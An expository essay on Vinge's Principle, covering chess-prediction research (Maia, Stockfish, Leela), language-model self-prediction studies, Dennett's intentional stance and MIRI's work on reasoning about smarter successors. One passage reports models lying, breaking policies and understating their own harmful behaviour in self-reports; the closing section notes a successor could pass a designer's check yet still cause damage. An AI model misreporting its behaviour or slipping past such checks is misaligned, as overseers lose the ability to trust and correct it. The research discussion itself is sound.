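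Later networks can catch up with earlier searches. Leela's 2026 transformer is rated 2466 with one evaluation per legal move, about level with AlphaZero's 2470 with a 400-try search. Both ratings use the same anchor, although they come from different tournaments. While networks have been catching up with earlier searches, the best available search has also improved.

Networks trained to imitate people sometimes play better than the people they imitate. *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) cites a network that trained on a large collection of games and played better than any of the players in it, apparently because the players' mistakes averaged out. A strong search makes fewer mistakes that averaging could remove.

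### Computing in advance

"Amortized" in the title of Ruoss and colleagues' paper refers to spreading computation over many later uses. Stockfish would have needed 8,864 days, or about 24 years, to produce their 15.3 billion values one at a time. The transformer plays worse than Stockfish but takes almost 1.5 seconds less per move than Stockfish takes to evaluate every legal move. It would have to choose about 520 million moves, or play 13 million forty-move games, to recover the time spent on the training data alone.

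Leela's trained network needs only one evaluation to choose a move, but its training took much more computation. Monroe and Chalmers used 500 million games of roughly 200 positions each, which comes to about 60 trillion evaluations at 600 per position.

This matters for Vinge's Principle because a trained network seems to predict a search with very little computation. It may have only a few milliseconds, but its weights contain the results of a vast amount of earlier searching, so they count as an aid. Without that training, the same network would choose moves more or less at random. Its ability to predict the search and its ability to play came from the same computation.

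### Positions unlike those in training

Earlier computation helps less in positions that differ from those in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest transformer on Chess960, a variant that randomizes the starting order of the back-row pieces. Its rating against other programs fell from 2054 in ordinary chess to 1539.

Mészáros and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict Stockfish's best move, using training data without positions that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens. They tested it on several kinds of unfamiliar position and compared its choices with those of a more recent version of Stockfish.

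| Positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's top move | Within Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Extra pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Two bishops on the same color | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Up to 15 white knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network had learned the rules well enough to make legal moves in nearly every position, but it matched Stockfish much less often. Part of this drop is weak evidence of poor play, because a starting position has several equally good moves. With fifteen extra knights, White probably has many winning moves, and the network may have chosen one that Stockfish didn't rank highly.

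Mészáros and colleagues had the network play whole games against five versions of Stockfish with reduced strength. It was 214 Elo points ahead of the second-weakest version in ordinary chess but 24 points behind it in Chess960. On Lichess, where it faced people as well as programs, its rating was about the same in both games, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also lose the benefit of memorized openings in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position.

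Horde changes the goal as well as the starting position. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. A version of Stockfish adapted to chess variants searches for moves that achieve the new goal. The network could only apply what it had learned about ordinary chess, and it finished last in the tournament, behind the weakest version of the engine. It won 76 of its 250 games as Black and 31 as White. Capturing pieces is useful in ordinary chess too, so some of what the network had learned still helped it as Black, but playing White with only pawns was unlike anything in its training.

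## Is greater competence enough to predict an agent?

A predictor that can name all of an agent's moves can play at least as well as the agent, but greater competence isn't enough to predict those moves. Stockfish at full strength beats every human player, but when researchers used versions of it to predict the moves of ordinary players on Lichess, the predictions were wrong about six times in ten.

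### How often engines guess human moves

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young et al. (2020) sorted Lichess players into nine groups by rating, from the 1100s to the 1900s. For each group, they took 10,000 games between its members and excluded the opening moves and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, which left about 500,000 positions. They then counted how often the player's move in each position matched the one an engine would play.

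"Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior: Chess as a Model System" tested 15 versions of Stockfish, each limited to a different search depth, and eight versions of Leela from different stages of its training. It also trained nine networks, called Maia, each on 12 million games from one rating group. Maia's design is based on Leela's, but Maia learned to predict the move a person had played, and it does not search ahead.

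| Predictor | Rating group it predicted best | Match rate for that group |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900s | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900s | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900s | 41.1% |
| Leela, early version | 1100s | 26.3% |
| Leela, strongest version | 1900s | 46.0% |
| Maia trained on the 1100s | 1200s | 50.8% |
| Maia trained on the 1500s | 1700s | 52.2% |
| Maia trained on the 1900s | 1900s | 52.9% |

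Every Maia network predicted every group better than any engine did. Maia's worst result was 46%, when the network trained on players rated in the 1900s predicted players rated in the 1100s. That was as good as the best result from any engine. Each Maia did best on players rated close to the level it had trained on.

Matching the agent's strength was not enough to predict its moves either. People who want an evenly matched computer opponent often limit how deeply an engine searches. The weakened engine loses more games, but not in the way a weak person does. At every search depth, even a depth of one, Stockfish matched the moves of players rated in the 1900s more often than those of weaker players. Stockfish is considerably stronger at depth 15 than at depth 11, yet it matched human moves almost equally often at both depths.

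Searching even made Maia a worse predictor. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had it explore ten lines of play before choosing a move, its match rate fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

### Maia's successors

The separate Maia networks sometimes made implausible predictions, for example that players at one level would find a move, players at the next level would blunder, and players above them would find it again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that receives both players' ratings. The probability it gave to the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27% of sampled positions, compared with 1% for the original networks.

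| Predictor | Skilled players | Advanced players | Masters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
| Leela, strongest version | 40.0% | 44.3% | 47.8% |
| Maia trained on the 1100s | 51.5% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
| Maia trained on the 1900s | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |

Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues built on the same transformer design that strengthened Leela, has the highest published rate for players of all levels. It predicts the human move in 57.1% of 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games. On the same positions, Maia-2 scores 52.0%, and the original Maia networks score 51.6% when the network closest to each player's rating is used. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced another transformer, Allie, which scores 55.7% and gains only 0.2 percentage points from a search based on human play.

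GPT-3.5, a general language model not designed for chess, scored 53.7% on this test, better than Maia-2. A likely reason is that GPT-3.5 receives the moves that led to the position, while Maia-2 receives only the position. Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3 improved substantially when it also received the seven previous positions. This information is almost useless for playing well because, apart from a few rules such as those on castling and repetition, the best move in chess doesn't depend on how the position arose. It helps with predicting people's moves because people follow plans, and their earlier moves reveal those plans.

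### Are stronger players easier to predict?

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, looks for cheating in chess by measuring how often players choose an engine's top move. His slides *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* describe a model that uses a player's rating to estimate a probability for each legal move. The model projects how often the player will match the engine and compares that with the actual number of matches. For example, if it projects a 45% match rate over 200 positions, the player should match about 90 times. If the choices were independent, the standard deviation would be about 7, so a player with 111 matches would be about three standard deviations above the projection. Regan adjusts for the dependence between successive choices. The test can raise suspicion without predicting any single move.

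Tang and colleagues found that Stockfish matched 36.9% of skilled players' moves and 44.6% of masters' moves. Stronger players are easier for an engine to predict because they find its move more often, and its prediction is right only when they do. The Maia network trained on players rated in the 1100s shows the opposite trend, because masters make fewer of the moves it learned from weaker players.

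Calculation begins to help a predictor when the players are very strong. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, kept Maia-3 fixed and trained a small additional network to adjust its forecasts using Stockfish's evaluations of the 16 likeliest moves. For Lichess players rated above 3000, the share of moves predicted correctly rose from 61.1% to 68.4%. A small part of that gain came from information about each player's style. Carlson first had to remove computer accounts and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules, which had supplied at least three quarters of the moves at that level.

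Carlson trained the same network with and without the engine's evaluations to isolate their effect. The evaluations reduced the average penalty for giving low probability to the moves played by 2.3% for players in the 2800s, 5.1% in the 2900s and 9.6% above 3000. They helped most where Maia-3's favorite move lost to a tactic that the player had seen and avoided. In Go, search improved forecasts of professionals' moves by about 2% but made no difference for amateurs. The chess results can't show at what rating the benefit begins, because Carlson did not supply engine evaluations for fast games by players below 2800.

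This fits Vinge's Principle. A predictor that can't see the tactic will get the elite player's move wrong. But seeing the tactic doesn't help it predict an amateur who would miss it.

### Why a better player guesses wrong

Several moves are often equally good, as in the endgame tables, so the player may choose a different one from the engine. Regan's slides therefore count agreement with the computer's first-listed move separately from agreement with any move of equal value. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Maia and Leela both became more accurate as the gap between the best and second-best moves widened.

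Players at the same level often choose different moves, which also limits how accurate any predictor can be. Even a predictor that knows exactly how often players at some level choose each move can do no better than guess the most common one, just as a copy of a language model can only guess the most likely token if it doesn't have the random draw. Maia-3's 57% may therefore be closer to the maximum than it looks, although the test doesn't show how close.

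Mistakes also follow patterns that an engine playing its best won't reproduce. Suppose 60% of club players fall into a certain trap. A predictor who knows this will name the losing move and be right 60% of the time, while a perfect player will name the refutation and be right at most 40%. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Maia predicted blunders better than Leela did, though both were less accurate on bad moves than on good ones.

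*Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou) identifies two such patterns in large collections of games. The average error per move grows as either side gains an advantage, and it grows much faster for people than for computers. For almost any size of advantage, a person's expected score is also 2 to 3% lower when it is their turn to move, probably because they have the next chance to make a mistake.

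Players of equal strength also differ in style. According to Carlson, researchers who retrained Maia on one person's games raised its match rate for that person by 4 to 5 percentage points, but they needed at least 5,000 games to do it. Carlson's more compact description of a player's style begins to help after about 60 moves, or roughly two games, and helps most with the weakest players, whose choices vary most.

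Finally, the player may not be trying to make the best move. In the fastest online games, people often care more about not running out of time than about playing well, which is why McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left those games out. An engine that evaluates only the position will keep predicting ambitious moves for someone who wants a safe one within a second.

### Learning from weaker players and beating them

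Averaging out people's mistakes can make a network stronger than anyone it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied how this happens by training transformers to continue written records of Lichess games one character at a time. The networks never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings. The three networks trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. Each played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish.

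When the networks almost always chose the move they rated most probable, the first reached a rating of about 1450 and the second about 1500. The third did not play better than its teachers.

Suppose that in some position each player finds the good move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six bad moves, each 10% of the time. A network that has learned these proportions and draws its move at random from them also finds the good move 40% of the time. If it instead always picks the most probable move, it finds the good move every time. Zhang and colleagues describe this second method as a majority vote among the players. They also prove that the random method can't beat the best player in the data if every player contributes equally, because an average can't exceed its largest member.

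The vote works only if players make different mistakes. If 60% of them fall into the same trap, the losing move is the most probable one, and the network will play it every time. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why the third network failed to improve on its teachers. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the moves in its training games varied less than those in the other two collections. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may be like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player isn't like a 2000 player who makes random errors.

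Choosing the most probable move raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average and by more than 5 in some positions. Most of the improvement came from a few positions, as in Keren's experiment with timely engine moves. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors this way is not evidence that a network can find ideas its teachers could not.

The example also shows that predicting and imitating are different tasks. The network that always names the good move predicts a player's move correctly 40% of the time, the highest possible rate, yet it plays better than all the players. The network that draws moves at random, at the players' own frequencies, plays exactly like them, mistakes included, but matches a given player's move only 22% of the time (0.4² + 6 × 0.1²). A predictor that always makes its best guess will therefore often be stronger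 than the agent and still mispredict most of its moves. AlphaGo Zero's network was an even clearer case, since it beat the network trained on human experts but predicted the experts' moves less well.

### Does a language model predict itself best?

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a stronger language model could predict a weaker one better than the weaker one predicts itself. In one type of question, the model reads the start of a sentence, such as "Near the summits of Mount", and must name the second letter of the word it would write next, without writing the word. If it would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u".

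"Looking Inward" (Binder et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which researchers trained Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, on 30,000 questions about its own behavior. They then trained GPT-4o, a more capable model from OpenAI, on the same number of questions about Llama. On sets of questions that neither model had seen, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. With more training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%, still below Llama's accuracy on itself.

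Binder and colleagues suggest that a model answers by working out its next word and then reading off the letter. In effect it runs a copy of itself, while the other model has only examples to learn from. This would explain why the models failed on longer outputs. When asked whether a movie review they would write would be positive or negative, they did no better than always giving the most common answer. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

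The advantage on short outputs may simply arise because nothing resembles a model more than the model itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this with 21 open models in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They compared the probabilities a model gave to two nearly identical sentences with its answer when asked which sentence was better English. If a model had special access to itself, its answers should follow its own probabilities more closely than those of a near twin, such as the same design trained from a different random start. They found no such advantage, and how well one model's answers followed another's probabilities depended only on how similar the two models were.

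Song and colleagues gave the models no practice at predicting themselves, so their result doesn't directly contradict Binder and colleagues'. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reconciles the two. It accepts that models predict themselves better, because they are working with their own learned concepts, but denies that this shows awareness of their own processing. On either explanation, Llama's advantage over GPT-4o came from being the agent predicted, and GPT-4o's greater ability did not make up for it.

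Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found no such advantage in a broader test, *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured how often models from six companies showed behaviors such as giving in to pressure, lying or breaking a policy under many conditions. They asked each model to predict its own rates and scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

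| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, from its own record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Another model, from the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general, from the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged, from the exact questions | 0.35 |
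| Other models' measured behavior, averaged | 0.53 |

The models' answers partly matched how AI assistants behave in general, but captured little of how each model differs from other assistants. The most capable models tested were more accurate about assistants in general but no more accurate about their own differences. The models' self-reports also understated harmful behavior compared with their answers about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar trained some models on the models' own records, but the training changed how the models behaved, so their self-reports partly described their behavior before training.

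The average of other models' behavior predicts a model's behavior well only where models behave alike. The correlation between the two was 0.83 when predicting which school and university subjects a model would find hard, but −0.09 on one test of whether an agent would break a company's policy. A model that differs from the rest can be predicted only from evidence about that model.

Such evidence can come from outside. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes training a separate model to forecast a reasoning model's behavior from a single record of its reasoning, using examples collected by querying the reasoning model. In *Context--Answer Metamodels* (2026), a forecaster takes as input the internal activity of one model, Qwen2.5, as it processes a question. It then predicts the average internal activity of newer models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, as they answer. This forecaster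 keeps most of the accuracy of one that uses the newer models' own activity as input. An older model can therefore provide much of the information needed to predict the general character of a newer model's answer, but not its exact words.

More capable models may also be easier to predict in one respect, just as strong chess players are easier for an engine to predict. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether an observer can use a model's probability judgments to predict its decisions, and the reverse. Weaker models' decisions followed their stated probabilities only loosely. Stronger models came closer to following a rule of acting whenever their probability estimate passed a fixed threshold, so the observer needed less information about each new setting.

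## What can an observer predict by assuming that an agent is rational?

An observer with no record of an agent's behavior and no copy of its program can still predict what it will do from its goals. Pedestrians expect a driver they have never met to stop at a red light, because drivers want to avoid crashes and fines. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method the intentional stance. The observer assumes that the agent is rational, works out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants.

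### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett's recurring example was a chess computer. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three strategies its opponent could use to predict its next move.

From the physical stance, the opponent applies the laws of nature to the machine's components and traces the electrical signals from the typed-in move to the printed reply. This would work in principle, but it involves far too many variables for anyone to do. The physical stance is useful mainly for predicting breakdowns. For example, anyone can predict that an unplugged computer won't answer.

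From the design stance, the opponent ignores the hardware and predicts the machine's moves by following its program's instructions, for example by working through Deep Blue's code on paper. The prediction is correct as long as the machine works as its designers intended.

From the intentional stance, a chess computer's opponent ignores the program and predicts that the computer will make the best move, given the rules, the goal of checkmate and what it knows. This assumes both that the computer is working and that its design is good enough to find the best move. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict by following the instructions, so an opponent did better to treat the machine like an intelligent person.

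*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) shows how much calculation an observer can save by assuming that an agent is rational. Its example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell turns on, turns off or stays as it is at each step, depending on how many of its eight neighbors are on. An observer who applies this rule can predict every cell perfectly. In principle, some 10 trillion cells could form a computer that plays chess against itself. Predicting its next move from the rule would require following trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand steps, or roughly 10^18 calculations. An observer who knew which patterns stood for which moves could instead look for White's best move and predict that.

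Predicting an agent's behavior by assuming it is rational is fast but leads to more errors. Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts that it often fails. Brown uses a more complicated pattern that predicts some of those failures but takes longer to calculate. Both can get rich if they allow for their error rates when they accept odds.

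### The observer's own best move

The intentional stance lets an observer predict a single chess move only when one option is clearly the best. According to Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), a typical position has many legal moves but perhaps half a dozen "with anything to be said for them". Dennett (1991) similarly estimates that the stance usually lets an observer rule out only 90% of the legal moves. With forty legal moves, that leaves four to six, so an observer who can't rank them has between a one in six and a one in four chance of naming the right one. Identifying one move out of forty takes about 5.3 bits of information, and narrowing the choice to six provides about half of that.

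Dennett gives three reasons why a prediction of this kind may fail. The observer may misjudge what the computer knows or wants. The computer's knowledge and goals may not favor any one move. Or the observer may be "not so good as the computer is at generating an optimal move". With the last reason, Dennett anticipated Vinge's Principle by more than twenty years, although he didn't go on to argue that a perfect predictor would play as well as the computer.

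His remark leads to a stronger result in the notation used earlier. Let b(s) be the move that the observer thinks is best in position s. Under the stance, the observer expects the best move, but the only candidate the observer has is b(s). The forecast f(s) therefore equals b(s) in every position, and V(f) = V(b), which is the observer's own average score. A club player who predicts Deep Blue this way is forecasting the moves of a club player. Believing that Deep Blue is rational does not improve these forecasts, even if the belief is well founded. The observer can improve them only by getting better at chess, or by using more time or computing power on each move.

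In 1971 this hardly mattered, because good club players could still beat the best chess programs and judge most moves at least as well. The stance also gives exact predictions wherever the observer can work out the right answer. Dennett was willing to bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would say 35. If he had asked them to multiply two forty-digit numbers on paper, he could still have predicted that most would get it right, but he would have had to do the multiplication himself to name the answer.

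### Kasparov and Mr. G

Because b(s) does not depend on the agent's strength, two players who share the goal of checkmate get the same forecast in the same position, even if one is far stronger. This is why Yudkowsky's amateur, in *Belief in Intelligence*, made the same guess for Kasparov as for Mr. G, the lesser grandmaster. The amateur's belief that Kasparov is better can be tested only against the results of the games.

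Suppose the amateur thinks Kasparov is 200 Elo points stronger than his opponent, and so expects him to average 0.76 points a game, compared with 0.5 if the two were equal. One game is weak evidence, because its result can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The standard deviation of a single result is at most 0.5, so the standard deviation of the average over sixteen games is at most 0.125. The difference between 0.76 and 0.5 is about twice that, so sixteen games would give reasonable evidence about who is stronger, even to an amateur who understood none of the moves.

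A predictor that has learned from records can give the two players different forecasts. Maia-2, for example, changes its probabilities with the players' ratings because it has learned what people at each level tend to play. Yudkowsky's conclusion applies to observers who rely only on their own idea of the best move. An observer who meets an agent stronger than any on record has to rely on that idea until the agent has a record of its own.

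### Destinations, blunders and cheese

To predict that the drive will end at the airport, Yudkowsky's visitor has to know that the friend driving wants the visitor to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city. The visitor doesn't need to know where the drive starts. If each of twenty intersections offers three directions, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences of turns, and the visitor may have no idea which one the friend will take.

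Yudkowsky contrasts the visitor's prediction with more familiar kinds. An astronomer predicts where the planets will be by starting with their present positions and calculating forward step by step. Sometimes a shortcut makes those steps unnecessary. If a coin starts heads up and turns over every minute, anyone can tell that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without imagining each turn. The same shortcut also works for every minute in between, whereas the visitor can predict the destination but not the route.

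In a similar example from Dennett, a listener hears Mrs. Gardner say on the telephone that her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss and should pick up a bottle of wine. The listener predicts that a car will pull up and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian physicist who tracks every particle makes the same prediction, but has to calculate, among much else, how the car brakes at an intersection five miles away to avoid a collision. To a Martian who didn't think in terms of beliefs and desires, the listener's success would look like magic. The listener can ignore the traffic because the husband will deal with whatever traffic he meets.

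An observer can make forecasts between these two levels of detail. Dennett notes that someone who takes the stance can't predict a politician's exact words, but may predict with great confidence that the politician will side with the unions. The observer can also rule actions out. For example, a chess computer won't take a knight if it can see that it would lose a rook as a result.

Ruling a move out usually takes less skill than finding the best one. An observer can show that a move loses by finding one good reply to it, but showing that a move is best requires comparing it with all the others. If a move allows checkmate on the next turn, even a beginner can prove that it loses and predict that Deep Blue will avoid it unless every other move also loses. Beginners judge less reliably when a move merely looks bad, since strong players sometimes give up a queen because they have seen a win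 several moves later. An observer's list of half a dozen sensible moves may therefore leave out the one that the stronger player chooses.

An observer can also use an agent's action to infer facts about the world. In Abram Demski's example, Alice wants cheese and Bob doesn't know where it is. Suppose Bob thinks the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. He can only give Alice a 50% chance of turning left. If she does turn left, and people like her choose the correct direction nine times in ten, Bob should be 90% sure that the cheese is on the left. He can then predict her next few steps with more confidence, or get the cheese himself.

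### From goals alone to complete prediction

Demski places observers on a spectrum according to how much they know compared with the agent. At one end is Vingean agency, where the agent, Alice, knows everything that the observer, Bob, knows and more, and he can only ask what would serve her goals. Bob doesn't think Alice is wrong about anything, so his best estimate of her beliefs is his own beliefs, and he has little reason to track hers separately. An amateur facing Deep Blue is in roughly Bob's position.

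At the other end, Alice's behavior is so simple that Bob can predict it completely. In between, each knows things that the other doesn't, and Bob can use Alice's beliefs to predict what she will do. In Dennett's 1971 paper, a mouse sees a cat at one mousehole and cheese at another, and everyone can predict that it will go for the cheese. Suppose there is a second cat behind the cheese, which the observer can see and the mouse can't. The observer should still predict that the mouse will go for the cheese, even though that is a bad choice, because the prediction depends on what the mouse believes as well as what it wants.

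A commenter on Demski's essay doubted that Bob could do without a separate account of Alice's beliefs even at the first end of the spectrum. In the commenter's example, Alice has just invented the theory of relativity. Bob, a mediocre physicist, knows she believes that time and space are relative but has no idea what this means, so he must keep using Newton's physics, which contradicts something he knows she believes. Demski replied that Bob can adopt the sentence "time and space are relative" as a belief without understanding it, much as a car owner believes that mechanics often need wrenches without knowing when they need them.

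Demski was less sure about a case where Alice covers a whiteboard with mathematics that Bob can't divide into statements. Bob might notice that she often writes a certain Greek letter and predict that she will write it again. But this forecast, like Maia's, is based on habits, and knowing Alice's goals doesn't help Bob make it.

How much Vingean agency something has depends on the observer. Demski knows how ants find the food in a house, so to Demski they have very little. Demski still usually thinks of them as simply finding the food, because that takes less effort.

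### Agents that are not rational

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Stephen Stich (2011) criticizes Dennett's "unfortunate infatuation with idealized rationality" and proposes a "derationalized" version of Dennett's idea. Dennett's rules attribute to an agent the beliefs it ought to have, given its senses and history, and the desires it ought to have, given its needs. Stich points out that logic, decision theory and evolutionary biology, even together, don't tell us what those beliefs and desires are. Until someone works out a fuller theory, observers have to rely on common sense.

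Stich describes an example of Dennett's in which engineers build two robots to match a woman named Mary. One robot, Ruth, has internal processes that closely follow Mary's. The other, Sally, arrives at the same actions by a different method, so its delays and errors may differ from Mary's. All three are the same from the intentional stance, which leaves out these differences in internal processes. If Mary always fell into a particular chess trap, someone who had studied Ruth could predict this, but someone who knew only Mary's beliefs and goals would expect her to avoid the trap.

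Dennett accepts that the intentional stance works less well for imperfect agents. In his 1971 paper he considers a creature that follows a rule of logic on some subjects and breaks it on others. An observer can replace the general rule with a separate one for each subject, but each correction makes prediction more laborious. Eventually the observer stops assuming rationality and predicts from the design stance instead. In his 1981 essay, Dennett recommends starting from perfect rationality and "revis[ing] downward as circumstances dictate". He adds that if people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe.

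The chess experiments support Stich's objection when the agent is weaker than the observer. Maia-2 predicted people's moves far better than Stockfish, which looks for the best move.

A stronger agent may make fewer mistakes, but the observer is also worse at recognizing them. Dennett says that people begin with a high opinion of a chess computer's rationality and lower it wherever they find flaws in its play. An amateur who sees Deep Blue make a strange move often can't tell whether it is a flaw or the start of a plan too deep to follow. The amateur may have to wait for the result of the game, and even then won't know which move caused a loss.

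### Thermostats and pinballs

A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* found it unremarkable that someone can know a result without knowing the actions that lead to it. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, an observer can predict the temperature of the room but not exactly when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. According to this reader, Kasparov's win and the drive to the airport are similar, because in each case the circumstances are unpredictable and the system adjusts its actions to them.

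A thermostat keeps a room at a predictable temperature through actions that are hard to predict, so this combination doesn't require intelligence. But its actions are hard to predict only because the observer doesn't know how the temperature will change. If the thermostat is set to 20°C and the thermometer shows 17°C, anyone can say that the heating will come on. An amateur looking at the same chessboard as Kasparov still can't predict his move without more skill at chess. Vinge's Principle is only about unpredictability that comes from the observer's lack of skill.

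Dennett applies the intentional stance to thermostats too, though he grants that an engineer who understands the mechanism doesn't need it. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests that talk of goals adds something when it identifies what varied behaviors have in common. An animal may seek food in many ways, prompted by different sensations, and a description of its physiology might not show what these ways share. Saying that the animal wants food does show it, and makes new predictions possible. A thermostat that closes one switch in response to one reading has no such variety of behavior for a goal to explain.

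Another reader compared Yudkowsky's examples to a pinball machine. The ball's path is hard to calculate, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom, and nobody concludes that gravity is intelligent. One reply was that someone who knew the chance of each bounce could calculate where the ball would end up without mentioning a goal. But knowing the chance of each of Kasparov's moves isn't enough to predict his win, as the imaginary RandomBlue showed. A pinball also ends up in the hole by almost any path, whereas most sequences of turns through a city don't lead to the airport. Another commenter pointed out that water never climbs a small rise to reach a longer slope on the other side. A driver, however, will go north for a mile to join a highway that runs south.

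### When the observer has the wrong goal in mind

If the observer is wrong about the agent's goal, the agent's competence makes the forecast worse. Suppose the friend has secretly arranged a farewell party across town. The better the friend knows the city, the more likely the visitor is to end up at the party.

Suppose the visitor is 95% sure that the friend is heading for the airport, and the friend gets where he is going 99% of the time. The chance that he arrives at the airport is then 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%. A perfect driver would raise it only to 95%, because the visitor can't be more sure that the friend will reach the airport than that he is heading there, unless the friend might end up there by accident.

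An observer who is wrong about an agent's goal can still predict some of what it will do. The friend will avoid crashing on the way to either place. Dennett argues in the same way about creatures on a distant planet. Their desires may be very unlike ours, but we can't suppose that they normally want to be destroyed.

Observers who are free to revise their view of an agent's goals can explain almost any behavior afterward. Dennett says that when people's predictions about someone fail, they first suppose that the person hadn't heard something or cared about something else, and only later doubt the person's rationality. The psychologist B. F. Skinner suspected that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires were empty because they fit any behavior too easily. Dennett answers that a prediction made in advance can fail, as his bet on the thousand mathematicians could have.

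Dennett accepts that an observer has to infer an agent's beliefs and desires together. He thinks the needs of survival and the effects of natural selection constrain these guesses for living things. For a chess program, the rules of the game constrain them. An observer of a new kind of machine may have neither constraint, and the machine's goal may differ from the one its designers intended.

### Approving a successor without knowing its moves

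Designers face the same limit when they build an agent smarter than themselves. According to Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, Deep Blue's programmers reasoned about how the program searched through possible moves, and formed a justified but abstract belief that it was trying to win and was doing so effectively. That belief was enough for them to run it without knowing which moves it would play against Kasparov.

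*Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 report by Fallenstein and Soares for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines how an AI system could reason reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report*, such a system has to reason about its successors abstractly, because Vinge's Principle rules out predicting their actions in detail.

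Arbital puts this as a rule that a designer should talk about a successor's actions "only inside of quantifiers". Quantifiers are logical terms such as "every" and "some". The designer doesn't try to show that the successor will take a particular action and that this action is acceptable. Instead, the designer tries to show that

for every action a, if the successor takes a, then a meets condition C.

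Suppose a program looks for two factors of a 300-digit number and prints them only after checking that their product equals that number. Its author can't say which numbers it will print but knows that any pair it prints will be correct. This remains true if someone replaces the search with a much cleverer one that the author doesn't understand, as long as the check stays in place.

Extending this to a successor that reasons about the world is harder. Suppose the successor acts only when it has proved that its action meets condition C. The designer then has to show that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same system of axioms and rules, T, the designer must prove in T that, for every action a, if T proves that a meets C, then a does meet C.

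In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem about consistent systems strong enough to do ordinary arithmetic. Such a system can prove "if this system proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. So T could prove the designer's general claim only if it could already prove that every possible action meets C, including the harmful ones, and a designer who used such a system would approve any action.

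One solution is to give the successor a weaker system that T can prove reliable. But the successor will need a still weaker system for its own successor, so each generation can prove less than the one before. Arbital uses the name tiling agents theory for research on agents that build successors very similar to themselves, like repeating floor tiles, and calls it the main line of work on the problem.

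Fallenstein and Soares studied proofs because the usual mathematical model of a rational agent doesn't reflect Vinge's Principle. In that model, called expected utility maximization, an agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. An ideal agent of this kind has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows, so if it knows a successor's program and what the successor will observe, it also knows what the successor will do.

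Demski later criticized the theorems that mathematicians use to justify this model for similar reasons. The theorems start with a complete account of an agent's choices, including choices it will never face, and show that the agent acts as if it had certain probabilities and values. No agent is ever smarter than an observer who has that account.

Fallenstein and Soares think that real agents are unlikely to base their behavior entirely on formal proofs. They study proofs because they consider proofs the best formal model of abstract reasoning available at the time. A proof would also protect the designer only against the dangers that condition C covers. If C leaves out a danger, a successor could satisfy C every time and still do damage, just as the friend can drive perfectly to the wrong place.

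According to Arbital, an agent reasons about its own future thoughts in the same way. A chess player deciding whether to think for another minute can't know in advance what they will conclude, or they wouldn't need the minute. They can expect only that the extra thinking will be aimed at winning. If they expected it to be aimed at losing, it would make sense to move immediately.

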